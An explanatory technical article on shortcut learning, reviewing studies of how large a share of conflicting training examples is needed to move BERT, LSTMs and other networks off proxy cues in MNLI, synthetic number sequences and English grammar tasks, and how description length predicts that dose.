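# How many conflicting training examples it takes to move a neural network off a proxy cue

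## What a conflicting example is and how a dose is measured

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the labels in a training set. Often several features of the data predict those labels about equally well. The network may then rely on one that its designers did not intend and that no longer predicts the labels in new data. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or reliance on a spurious correlation. A common remedy is to add training examples in which the competing features point to different labels. The number needed ranges from a few examples in a thousand to half the training set or more.

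### Shared words as a sign of entailment

A much-studied case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The usual training set, MNLI, holds 392,702 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on MNLI. BERT learns in two stages. In pretraining, it predicts hidden words in a large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning adds a small classifier on top of the network and continues training all the parameters on a smaller set of labeled examples for one task.

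The fine-tuned BERT network labeled about 84% of MNLI's own test pairs correctly. McCoy and colleagues then tested it on HANS, a new set of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. BERT was nearly always correct when the premise implied the hypothesis, as "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" implies "Tourists helped the lawyer". Its accuracy was 0% on pairs where the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and so was not implied by it.

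The training data partly support the rule that shared words mean entailment. Among the MNLI pairs with complete overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 that were not, so the rule fails on about 11% of them. Those 261 failures may not have been enough to keep a network from learning the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a network could fit those with a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Ignorance of grammar is a less likely explanation for BERT's use of the rule, since BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT did very well on new pairs from the same templates, but they did not determine how many added pairs were needed.

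The few exceptions already in MNLI have some effect. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes through the data instead of the typical three or four. It scored 62.5% on HANS as a whole, compared with an earlier figure of 53.8% and 50% for guessing. RoBERTa-large, a bigger network with about ten times as much pretraining text, reached 77.1%. When Tu and colleagues deleted the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap, these gains shrank and eventually vanished for most models. Deleting the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The problem persisted in a later retest by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, where the smaller standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa scored about 52% and 74%.

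### The four-way partition

The *target cue* is the feature that always determines the correct label, in this case whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The *proxy cue*, here complete word overlap, is a feature that agrees with the target cue in most or all training examples but may not elsewhere. A training example is *ambiguous* if both cues predict the same label, and *conflicting* if they predict different labels and the example is labeled according to the target cue. Papers also call conflicting examples counterexamples, or disambiguating, inoculating or spurious-only examples.

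Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, sort examples into four cells according to which cues are present. Word counts by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, make it possible to fill in the cells for nearly all of MNLI:

| | Complete overlap | No complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | both cues: 2,139 | target only: 128,402 |
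| Not entailed | proxy only: 241 | neither cue: 260,940 |

The "both" and "neither" cells hold the ambiguous examples, and the other two hold the conflicting ones. A proxy-only example is evidence that the proxy is not sufficient for the label, while a target-only example is evidence that it is not necessary. In MNLI, a third of the data (128,402 pairs) is target-only. These pairs rule out the idea that a sentence pair is an entailment *only* if the words overlap, but they are not evidence against the rule BERT appeared to follow, that overlap is enough for entailment. Only 241 pairs in MNLI count against that rule.

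Even that number depends on how researchers detect the cue. McCoy and colleagues found 261 such pairs and Tu and colleagues found 727, presumably because they matched words differently.

One of the two conflicting cells is easier to fill than the other. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) point out in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* that a few templates can produce any number of overlapping pairs without entailment, whereas entailed pairs without overlap probably need human writers. Most attempts to repair a training set have therefore used proxy-only examples. Jha and colleagues varied both kinds, and Lovering and colleagues varied the proxy-only kind alone.

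### Dose, count and threshold dose

The *dose* is the share of the whole training set that consists of conflicting examples, and the *count* is their absolute number. McCoy and colleagues' 261 conflicting pairs are 11% of the overlapping pairs in MNLI, but a dose of only 0.07%. As a remedy, they added 30,000 pairs to the training set. Half of these agreed with the overlap rule, so the conflicting ones made up about 3.5% of the enlarged set.

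The same dose can mean very different numbers of examples. A dose of 0.1% is 200 examples in a training set of 200,000 but only two in a training set of 2,000, and Lovering and colleagues used both sizes. The dose also depends on whether the conflicting examples replace others or are added to them. Replacing 100,000 of 200,000 examples with conflicting ones gives a dose of 50%, while adding 100,000 conflicting examples to the original 200,000 gives 33%.

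The *threshold dose* is the smallest tested dose at which the trained network meets a stated criterion for following the target cue. Take an invented experiment with 10,000 training examples, in which the experimenter trains a fresh network at each dose and then measures accuracy on new proxy-only examples:

| Dose | Count | Accuracy on proxy-only test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5% |
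| 1% | 100 | 48% |
| 5% | 500 | 91% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 97% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99.8% |

With a criterion of 99% accuracy, the threshold dose is 20%. With 95% it is 10%, and with 90% it is 5%. The same seven networks thus yield thresholds that differ by a factor of four. The choice of doses matters as well. All the table shows is that accuracy passes 99% somewhere between 10% and 20%. An experimenter who had also tried 12% might have reported 12%, and one who had skipped 20% would have reported 50%. A published threshold is best read as the upper end of an interval, and on widely spaced doses like these the interval can be large. (The doses in the table are the ones that Lovering and colleagues used. Their criterion was an F-score above 0.99; the F-score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives that the network finds.)

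Real data show the same sensitivity. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added small sets of sentence pairs to MNLI. In each pair, the hypothesis is the premise with its subject and object swapped. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each set size and tested it on HANS.

| Added pairs | Accuracy on subject-object swaps | Accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs |
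|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 101 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 405 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,215 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

On the swaps alone, 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, are enough for perfect accuracy. On the wider group of sentence types, accuracy stays below 75% at every tested amount. Whether about 400 examples were enough to move BERT off the overlap rule, or even 1,215 were too few, therefore depends on which sentences are used for testing. Min and colleagues suggest testing more sizes to get a clearer picture. Even with zero added pairs, the training set contains a few hundred proxy-only pairs that were already in MNLI.

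A criterion based only on proxy-only examples has another weakness, because a network could meet it by never answering "entailment" when the words overlap. Something similar happened here when accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell from 0.96 to 0.77 as accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose.

### The same idea for agents

Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards instead of labels. The network, called the *agent*, acts in an environment, often a video game, and receives a number called the *reward* as it goes. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes, to raise the return. A *level* is one layout of the environment and is roughly equivalent to a single example in classification.

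Two goals can coincide in training, as two cues can. In the game CoinRun, an agent that always finds the coin at the far end of the level earns the same reward whether it pursues the coin or the far end. If someone then moves the coin and the agent runs past it to the end, this is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the proxy goal. The equivalent of a conflicting example here is a *distinguishing level*, where pursuing the proxy goal reduces the agent's reward. The dose is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.

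### Description length

Threshold doses vary so much that it would be useful to predict them in advance. One possible predictor is how quickly a network learns each cue when trained on that cue alone. Researchers usually express this as *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a cue's labels using a model that learns from the labels already sent. This method, called prequential or online coding, goes back to 1984 work in statistics by Dawid and Rissanen. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used it to study what language models represent.

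Suppose a sender has a list of inputs with their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. They have identical untrained networks and have agreed on the training procedure, down to the random numbers it uses. If a network gives probability *p* to the correct label, an efficient code can transmit that label in −log₂ *p* bits. The label takes 1 bit when *p* = 0.5, about 0.01 bits when *p* = 0.99, and 6.6 bits when *p* = 0.01, so it takes many more bits when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

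1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without help from the network, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver each train their network on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the trained network's predictions and pays the resulting number of bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label. The description length is the sum of the payments.

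If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, … , t_S, and θᵢ stands for the parameters after training on the first tᵢ labels, then

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *x* are the inputs and *y* the labels. Nobody transmits anything in practice. The experimenter trains the network on larger and larger portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portion that comes next.

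Here is an invented example with 1,600 yes-or-no labels. A code that ignored the inputs would cost 1 bit per label, or 1,600 bits.

| Labels sent | Trained on | Fast cue: bits per label | Fast cue: cost | Slow cue: bits per label | Slow cue: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 180 |
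| 401–800 | 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.10 | 80 |
| Total | | | 142 | | 700 |

After training on all 1,600 labels, the network might score close to 100% on either cue. The description length reflects how much data the network needed to reach that score, which final accuracy would not show.

*Relative extractability* is the proxy's description length divided by the target's. If the fast cue is the proxy and the slow cue is the target, it is 142/700, or about 0.2. If the roles are swapped, it is about 4.9. Higher values mean that the target is easier to learn relative to the proxy, and in Lovering and colleagues' experiments they tended to go with smaller threshold doses. Lovering and colleagues measured the proxy's description length by training a network to tell proxy-only examples from "neither" examples, and the target's by training it to tell target-only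 examples from "neither" examples. They could seldom construct target-only examples with English sentences, so for those they measured the target's description length by comparing "both" examples with proxy-only ones.

There is some theoretical support for reading a description length as the complexity of the cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the total into two parts: the bits needed to encode the labels at the network's final loss, and the extra bits used while it was learning. This excess estimates the size of the learned model. With the last block's rate as the final loss, it is 126 bits for the fast cue and 540 for the slow one. The argument that the excess contains the model's description was informal until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the excess gives an upper bound on the description length of the parameters. The bound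 is relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce on those inputs, so it concerns complexity for a particular learner, and another network could rank the same two cues in the opposite order.

The description length also depends on the method used to compute it. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports much shorter description lengths on standard image datasets than earlier work, and finds that learning continuously while revisiting old examples compares well with the usual block-by-block estimate. Small early blocks can inflate the result. For one of Lovering and colleagues' cues, the description length of 200,000 yes-or-no labels was nearly 400,000 bits, about twice what it would be if the network ignored the inputs, because the network overfitted the first few blocks and then made confident mistakes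 on the next ones. A ratio of two description lengths from the same procedure is probably safer than either number alone, though overfitting may not affect both cues equally.

The experiments on language models, synthetic tasks and game-playing agents raise two questions. The first is how threshold doses compare across these domains, given that the criteria, tested doses and training set sizes all differ. The second is whether the size of a dose measures how complex a cue is, or mostly reflects the network, its pretraining and the proxy competing with the target.

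## Number sequences: dropping the proxy without learning the target

MNLI is poorly suited to studying doses because its sentences contain many cues and BERT starts with what it learned in pretraining. Two studies led from Brown University avoid both problems by using lists of numbers and a network with no pretraining. Jha and colleagues ran the first, and Lovering and colleagues reused most of its design before testing English sentences.

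Each input is a sequence of ten whole numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the label is yes or no. The numbers are only symbols to the network, which has no information that 7 is closer to 8 than to 4,000. The proxy cue is always the presence of the number 2 somewhere in the sequence. The target cue is one of four:

- the sequence contains a 1;
- it begins with the same number twice;
- it has the same number twice in a row anywhere (an "adjacent duplicate");
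- its first number equals its last.

The starting training set has 200,000 sequences. Half contain both cues and are labeled yes, and half contain neither and are labeled no, so all of them are ambiguous. The network is a one-layer LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its memory at each step, followed by a small classifier that turns the memory into an answer.

Jha and colleagues also tested their networks on numbers that did not appear in training. Otherwise, a network could do well on the three targets that involve a repeated number by memorizing particular pairs, such as 11 followed by 11, instead of learning to detect repetition.

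### How hard the four targets are to learn

Both studies measured description lengths on 200,000 examples. Encoding that many yes-or-no labels without using the sequences would take 200 kilobits (thousands of bits). With number sequences, Lovering and colleagues could measure each target in both ways described earlier, so the table has two columns for the targets.

| Target cue | Jha and colleagues | Lovering and colleagues, "both" vs. proxy-only | Lovering and colleagues, target-only vs. "neither" |
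|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 80 | 176 | 194 |
| Adjacent duplicate | 250 | 242 | 249 |
| First equals last | 120 | 398 | 607 |

(All figures are in kilobits.) The proxy took about 0.4 kilobits, so "contains 1" is about as easy to learn as the proxy, and the other targets are hundreds of times harder. The hardest target was the adjacent duplicate for Jha and colleagues and "first equals last" for Lovering and colleagues. Their figures for the adjacent duplicate are close, but "first equals last" took more than three times as many bits in the later study. Differences in the network or the examples compared may explain this gap. The order of these two targets deserves little weight, because most of their figures are above 200 kilobits, a sign of the overfitting described earlier.

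In the first version of their paper, from April 2020, Jha and colleagues reported a related result they could not explain. That version used shorter sequences and 10,000 training examples. When they cut the vocabulary to 5,000 numbers, "first equals last" became harder for the network to adopt than the other targets, but the order of difficulty when they trained networks on each target alone stayed much the same.

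The four targets also leave a large gap in relative extractability, which is about 1.26 for "contains 1" and 0.002 or less for the other three. The experiment can therefore compare an easy target with hard ones, but it cannot show how the threshold dose changes in between. In the final version of their paper, Lovering and colleagues concede that more cues with a wider spread would strengthen the result.

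### Proxy-only examples alone

Lovering and colleagues replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the training set with proxy-only sequences and tested each network on 1,000 sequences from each of the four cells. When the target was "contains 1", the network made no errors with 0.1% proxy-only sequences (200 of 200,000). With "first equals last" as the target, it still failed when proxy-only sequences were a large part of the training set.

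On the harder targets, the networks eventually reached high accuracy on "both" sequences but not on target-only ones. Comparing four rules that a network might follow shows how this can happen. In this example, the target is "first equals last" and the sequences have five numbers instead of ten.

| Sequence | Cell | Correct answer | Rule A: yes if there is a 2 | Rule B: always no | Rule C: yes if there is a 2 *and* first equals last | Rule D: yes if first equals last |
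|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 11 12 7 | both | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| 7 2 11 12 4 | proxy only | no | **yes** | no | no | no |
| 7 4 11 12 7 | target only | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** | yes |
| 7 4 11 12 9 | neither | no | no | no | no | no |

(Bold marks wrong answers.) At a dose of zero, rules A, C and D all fit the training data perfectly, and A is by far the easiest to learn. At a dose of 10%, rule A gives the wrong answer on 20,000 training sequences, so training penalizes the network for using it. Rule B would be worse, with about 90,000 errors. At 50%, rule A makes 100,000 errors and rule B makes about 50,000.

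Rules C and D make no errors at any of these doses, because they differ only on target-only sequences and the training set has none. Raising the dose from 0.1% to 50% therefore increases rule A's errors but provides no evidence for D, the intended rule, over C. A network that follows rule C no longer answers yes on the proxy alone, but it has not learned that matching ends alone are enough for a yes. It would still score 100% on any test made of the other three cells.

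The result for "contains 1" was different even though its training data also contained no target-only sequences. A plausible reason is the order in which the network learns the cues. When the target is hard, the network learns the proxy first. It then correctly answers no to every training sequence without a 2, so it makes no errors on those sequences from which it could learn to detect matching ends. It needs the target only to sort the sequences that do contain a 2. When the target is as easy as the proxy, the network can learn both at the same time, and once it has learned the target, the proxy adds nothing. Lovering and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also note that "use" of a cue means only that the network's answers agree with it, so the rules in the table describe the network's behavior and not its inner workings.

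Jha and colleagues found the same pattern when they added proxy-only sequences to the training set. For the adjacent duplicate and "first equals last", average accuracy reached 100% in the other three cells but never became high on target-only sequences, even with 100,000 proxy-only sequences added. They interpret this much as in rule C, with the network using the target in some cases but still answering no whenever there is no 2.

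### Which kind of conflicting example helps

Under Rule A, a 2 means yes and the absence of a 2 means no. Proxy-only sequences contradict the first part, and target-only sequences contradict the second. To separate the effects of the two kinds of sequence, Jha and colleagues added 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 of each, in all 100 combinations. They trained 1,191 networks in total, covering four targets with about three random restarts for each combination.

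They then fitted a linear regression that predicts accuracy in each cell from the logarithms of the two counts. It controls for the size of the training set and the balance of yes and no labels, both of which change as sequences are added. Each coefficient below is the change in predicted accuracy when the logarithm of a count rises by one standard deviation, which is roughly a thirtyfold increase in the count.

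| Accuracy on | More proxy-only sequences | More target-only sequences |
|---|---|---|
| proxy-only | +0.37 | −0.14 |
| target-only | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.46 |
| both | −0.44 | +0.28 |
| neither | −0.11 | −0.72 |

Each kind of training sequence mostly improves accuracy on test sequences of the same kind. Proxy-only sequences, the kind that most repair efforts use, have almost no effect on target-only accuracy. In the right-hand column, the network seems only to have become more likely to answer yes, since accuracy rises in the two cells where yes is correct and falls in the two where it is wrong.

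These are averages over all four targets. For the three that Jha and colleagues found easier, both kinds of sequence improved accuracy on both conflicting cells, but the effect on the matching cell was roughly three to five times as large. For the fourth, the adjacent duplicate, target-only sequences slightly lowered proxy-only accuracy, and proxy-only sequences had no significant effect on target-only accuracy.

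The full grid for the adjacent duplicate shows how the effect of one kind of sequence depends on the number of the other, which a regression of this type cannot show because it gives each kind a single slope. When the training set held 0 or 10 target-only sequences, no number of proxy-only sequences changed the error on target-only tests. The reverse was also true. When target-only sequences made up about 1% of the data, adding proxy-only sequences sometimes increased the error. Jha and colleagues suspect that the network then had enough data to learn something beyond the proxy but too little to learn what a duplicate is, so it relied on particular pairs of numbers that didn't help on the test vocabulary.

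They also calculated how much information the presence of each cue gives about the network's answer (the *mutual information*, here between 0 and 1 bit). A network that follows only the target would score 1 for the target and 0 for the proxy. When the target was "contains 1", networks came close to this even with 10,000 "both" sequences for every proxy-only one, or ten proxy-only sequences in all. When the target was the adjacent duplicate, equal numbers of "both" and proxy-only sequences brought the proxy's score close to 0, but the target's score stayed well below 1 unless the training data also included many target-only sequences.

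How far this applies to a real dataset depends on which cells already contain many examples. MNLI has many target-only pairs and few proxy-only pairs, so a rule like C would fail on a third of the training data. Adding proxy-only pairs is therefore a more promising remedy there than it was in the number sequences.

### Two phases as the count grows

Jha and colleagues also looked at how accuracy changes as the number of one kind of sequence increases, averaging over all amounts of the other kind. They found that accuracy changes in two phases, which are clearest for target-only sequences.

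At first the networks behaved according to rule A. As the number of target-only sequences rose to about 2,000, or 1% of the training data, accuracy increased on the target-only and "both" cells but stayed flat or fell on the proxy-only and "neither" cells. If the networks were beginning to detect the target, accuracy should not fall in any cell. Jha and colleagues conclude that the networks were replacing the proxy rule "no 2 means no" with another proxy rule, "no 2 means yes". Above about 2,000 sequences, accuracy rose in all four cells. A rule based on the 2 alone cannot produce that pattern, so by this point the networks must have been using the target.

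The turn is easier to see in the network's rate of yes answers on "both" sequences minus its rate on proxy-only sequences. All of these sequences contain a 2, so the difference would be zero for a network that responds only to the 2. The rate on target-only sequences minus the rate on "neither" sequences would also be zero for such a network, because none of those sequences contain a 2. Both differences stayed flat in the first phase and climbed toward 1 in the second.

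The evidence for two phases is stronger than the evidence for what the network does in the first. With 2,000 target-only sequences in the training set, 50 sequences without a 2 are still labeled no for every one labeled yes. A network that followed the rule "no 2 means yes" would get nearly all the training sequences without a 2 wrong. More likely, the actual network's errors on the test sequences only shifted toward what that rule would produce. Memorizing pairs of numbers could cause this shift, since the pairs would work on the training vocabulary but not on the test vocabulary. Jha and colleagues call their rule-based account qualitative and informal.

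Adding proxy-only sequences produced similar phases with more variation between networks. The main difference was that target-only accuracy rose much more slowly in the second phase, especially for the two hardest targets.

Jha and colleagues always started from 200,000 sequences, so they also could not tell whether the turning point depends on the number of conflicting examples (2,000) or their share of the training data (1%). The April 2020 version of their paper rules out the simpler explanation that the networks improved only because they had more data. Extra ambiguous examples did not help, and replacing ambiguous examples with conflicting ones worked about as well as adding conflicting ones.

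### Separate thresholds for leaving the proxy and adopting the target

Describing these results takes two threshold doses. The first is the smallest dose at which the network stops treating the proxy as sufficient, meaning that it gets proxy-only examples right and still gets "both" examples right. The second is the smallest dose at which it also gets target-only examples right. For "contains 1", Lovering and colleagues' networks had passed both thresholds at 0.1%. For "first equals last", they did not reach the second at any tested dose, and the comparison of rules C and D suggests that a higher dose of proxy-only examples would not have helped.

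Which threshold matters depends on the purpose. Jha and colleagues give the example of fairness, where the main aim may be to stop a network from linking a protected attribute such as gender to a particular label. Accuracy on proxy-only examples measures that directly. If the network must also work on new data without the proxy, accuracy on target-only examples matters too. Adding a few examples can look like a success if the network is tested only on examples of that kind, even though it has become worse on others.

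In their experiments with English sentences, Lovering and colleagues left target-only examples out of both the training and test sets. The threshold doses from those experiments therefore show when a network stops relying on the proxy alone, but not whether it would recognize the target when the proxy is absent.

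## Grammar tasks: the dose needed and how easily each cue is learned

In the number sequences, the target was either about as easy to learn as the proxy or hundreds of times harder. Lovering and colleagues covered the range in between with English sentences, mostly using networks pretrained on English. They built 20 pairs of target and proxy cues, fine-tuned five networks on each pair at seven doses, and compared the threshold doses with the description lengths of the cues. Pairs with a relatively easy target tended to need smaller doses, but the strength of this relationship varies considerably with the network and the method of calculation.

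### Twenty pairs of cues

The network has to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. In each pair, the target cue is whether the sentence obeys one of three rules of English:

- *Subject-verb agreement*: a verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the girls are playing", even if other nouns come between them.
- *Negative polarity items*: words such as "ever" need a context like negation. "No girl ever played" is fine, but "a girl ever played" is not.
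- *Filler-gap dependencies*: "recognize" normally needs an object, but a word like "what" earlier in the sentence can take its place. "I know what you recognized" is grammatical, and "I know that you recognized" is not.

The proxies are simpler properties, such as the sentence's length or tense, the presence of certain words, or whether its nouns are singular. The table has one pair for each rule.

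| Target cue | Proxy cue | Both cues (grammatical) | Neither cue (ungrammatical) | Proxy only (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with subject | Noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| "Ever" has a suitable context | Sentence has a negation word | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
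| Gap has a matching "what" or "who" | Main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I know that he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

("Wound" is the present tense of the verb meaning "injure".) Seven of the 20 pairs concern agreement, four concern polarity items and nine concern filler-gap dependencies. Some pairs repeat the same cues in longer, more nested sentences, and one filler-gap pair has no deliberately added proxy.

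For the agreement pair in the first row, the starting training set has 1,000 "both" sentences and 1,000 "neither" sentences. A network can separate them by checking whether "teachers" agrees with the verb, or by checking whether the noun just before the verb is "lawyer" or "lawyers". Either method labels every training sentence correctly. The two methods give different answers on proxy-only sentences, where "lawyer" is singular but "teachers" does not agree with "wounds". In a training set of 2,000, the tested doses of 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% amount to 2, 20, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 proxy-only sentences. The test set has 1,000 new sentences of each of the three kinds.

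Neither set includes target-only sentences. They would be easy to write for this pair ("The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman"), but hard or impossible for the other two rules. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* explains in an appendix to its final version that a correct "ever" always needs a trigger such as "no", and a network could memorize the list of triggers. A correct filler-gap sentence always needs both the "what" and the gap. The appendix also concedes that target-only sentences would have strengthened the argument for the agreement pairs.

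The five networks are BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and an LSTM. GPT-2 is a 2019 OpenAI model that predicts the next word, and T5 is a Google model from the same year that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. The LSTM's only pretraining is GloVe, a ready-made table that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 20 pairs at seven doses with three random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, for a total of 420 runs per network.

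### Measuring how easy each cue is to learn

Lovering and colleagues measured the target's description length without target-only sentences, by training each network to separate "both" sentences from proxy-only ones. All of these contain the proxy, so the network can tell them apart only by the target. In the agreement pair, it has to separate "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound" from "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds". For the proxy's description length, it has to separate "lawyer wounds" from "lawyers wounds" after the same opening words.

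They let all of the network's parameters change during this training. Voita and Titov had used description length to measure how easily a classifier can read labels from representations that the network already has. Lovering and colleagues' version instead measures how fast the whole network learns the cue under fine-tuning, which is closer to what happens in the main experiment. (It may be too close, since the target's description length comes from the same sentences that the dose consists of.)

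For the simpler version of the agreement pair, the description lengths in bits are:

| Network | Proxy | Target | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77 | 93 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 11 | 14 | 0.79 |
| T5 | 174 | 166 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | 199 | 428 | 0.46 |
| GloVe LSTM | 535 | 5,122 | 0.10 |

The sentences are the same in every row, but for T5 the target is slightly easier to learn than the proxy, and for the LSTM it is about ten times harder. RoBERTa's description lengths are so much smaller than the other models', for this pair and the others, that they may be in a different unit, though that would not affect the ratio.

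Networks also differ in which rules are hardest to learn. Averaged over the pairs for each rule, agreement is the easiest for BERT (155 bits, against 259 for polarity items and 305 for filler-gap dependencies) but the hardest for GPT-2 (598 bits, against 295 for polarity items and 378 for filler-gap dependencies). Because these figures depend on the network, they cannot rank the three rules by complexity in general.

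Across the 20 pairs, BERT's relative extractability runs from 0.05 to 11, and the target is easier than the proxy in seven of them.

### Threshold doses fall as the target gets relatively easier

A pair's threshold dose is the lowest dose at which the network's F-score exceeds 0.99. A network that relied on the proxy alone would accept all 1,000 "both" sentences and all 1,000 proxy-only sentences, for an F-score of 0.67. A network that accepts every "both" sentence can wrongly accept at most 20 of the 2,000 ungrammatical sentences and still exceed 0.99. Rejecting every sentence gives an F-score of 0, so a network cannot reach the threshold simply by rejecting more sentences. The four pretrained networks exceeded 0.99 at some dose on all 20 pairs, but the LSTM did so on only 11.

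Lovering and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the threshold dose and four measures of extractability. This statistic compares the pairs' ranking by threshold with their ranking by extractability. It is −1 if the threshold always falls as extractability rises, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Network | Ratio (proxy ÷ target) | Difference (proxy − target) | Proxy alone | Target alone |
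|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The correlations mostly have the expected signs. A proxy with a long description length is hard to learn, so moving the network off it takes fewer conflicting examples, while a target with a long description length tends to raise the dose. The ratio of the two description lengths and the difference between them predict the dose about equally well, and usually better than either length alone. RoBERTa is an exception, because the proxy's description length predicts the dose as well as the ratio does. Nearly all of RoBERTa's targets have description lengths between 12 and 21 bits, which is too little variation to help much with prediction.

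With only 20 pairs, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about −0.5 to −0.9 for BERT and almost 0 to −0.8 for GPT-2, so the order of the networks in the table means little. The thresholds can take only seven values, which leaves many ties. A rank correlation also shows only that the dose tends to fall as the target gets easier, not by how much.

The LSTM's correlation between ratio and threshold deserves the least weight. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even with no proxy present, and most of those needed a dose of 50%, so its thresholds hardly vary. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with the area under the validation loss curve, another measure of how fast a network learns, its correlation went from −0.58 to 0.02. The correlations for the other four models remained negative, at −0.64 for BERT, −0.72 for RoBERTa,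 −0.81 for T5 and −0.56 for GPT-2.

### What changed in the final version

The final version of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* changes this analysis in two ways. It leaves out pairs in which the network could not learn one of the cues to 90% accuracy in isolation. In the main text, it also replaces the threshold dose with the average F-score over all doses, on the grounds that an average is easier to understand. An appendix still gives the threshold correlations.

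| Network | Ratio and threshold, all 20 pairs | Ratio and threshold, final version | Ratio and average F-score, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.73 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.14 |

The last column is positive because an easier target should raise the average score. For GPT-2, the correlation with the threshold is no longer statistically significant. The filter removed only two pairs for the pretrained networks. Judging by the description lengths, these were the two filler-gap pairs in which the proxy is whether the nouns are singular. BERT's description lengths for that proxy were above 3,000 bits, while those for every other proxy were at most 319 bits. Pairs this extreme can raise a correlation if they also have low thresholds.

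GPT-2's performance does still follow relative extractability, which has a correlation of 0.73 with its average F-score. The dose at which its F-score crosses 0.99 seems to be noisy. The average uses the F-score at all seven doses, whereas the threshold depends only on the first dose that passes.

The final version also weakens the case for the ratio as the best predictor. For T5, the target's description length alone now has a correlation of 0.81 with the threshold, compared with −0.55 for the ratio and −0.03 for the proxy's description length alone. For RoBERTa, the correlation is −0.69 for the proxy alone and 0.04 for the target alone. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* still concludes that relative measures do better in most cases, which is fair for BERT and GPT-2, but no single formula works best for every network.

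### Pairs that needed no conflicting examples

When the target was clearly easier to learn than the proxy, the pretrained networks adopted the target even at a dose of zero, rejecting test sentences that contained only the proxy. Both cues predicted every training label at that dose, so the preference must come from biases the networks had before they were trained on the task.

The most extreme pairs are not very informative. BERT could barely learn whether a filler-gap sentence had singular nouns, so it could hardly use that as a shortcut. The agreement pairs offer a better comparison. In one, the proxy is whether the verb agrees with the nearest noun, a mistake that people also make. For BERT, agreement with the true subject took 113 bits and agreement with the nearest noun took 305. For GPT-2, agreement with the true subject took more bits, 463 compared with 348.

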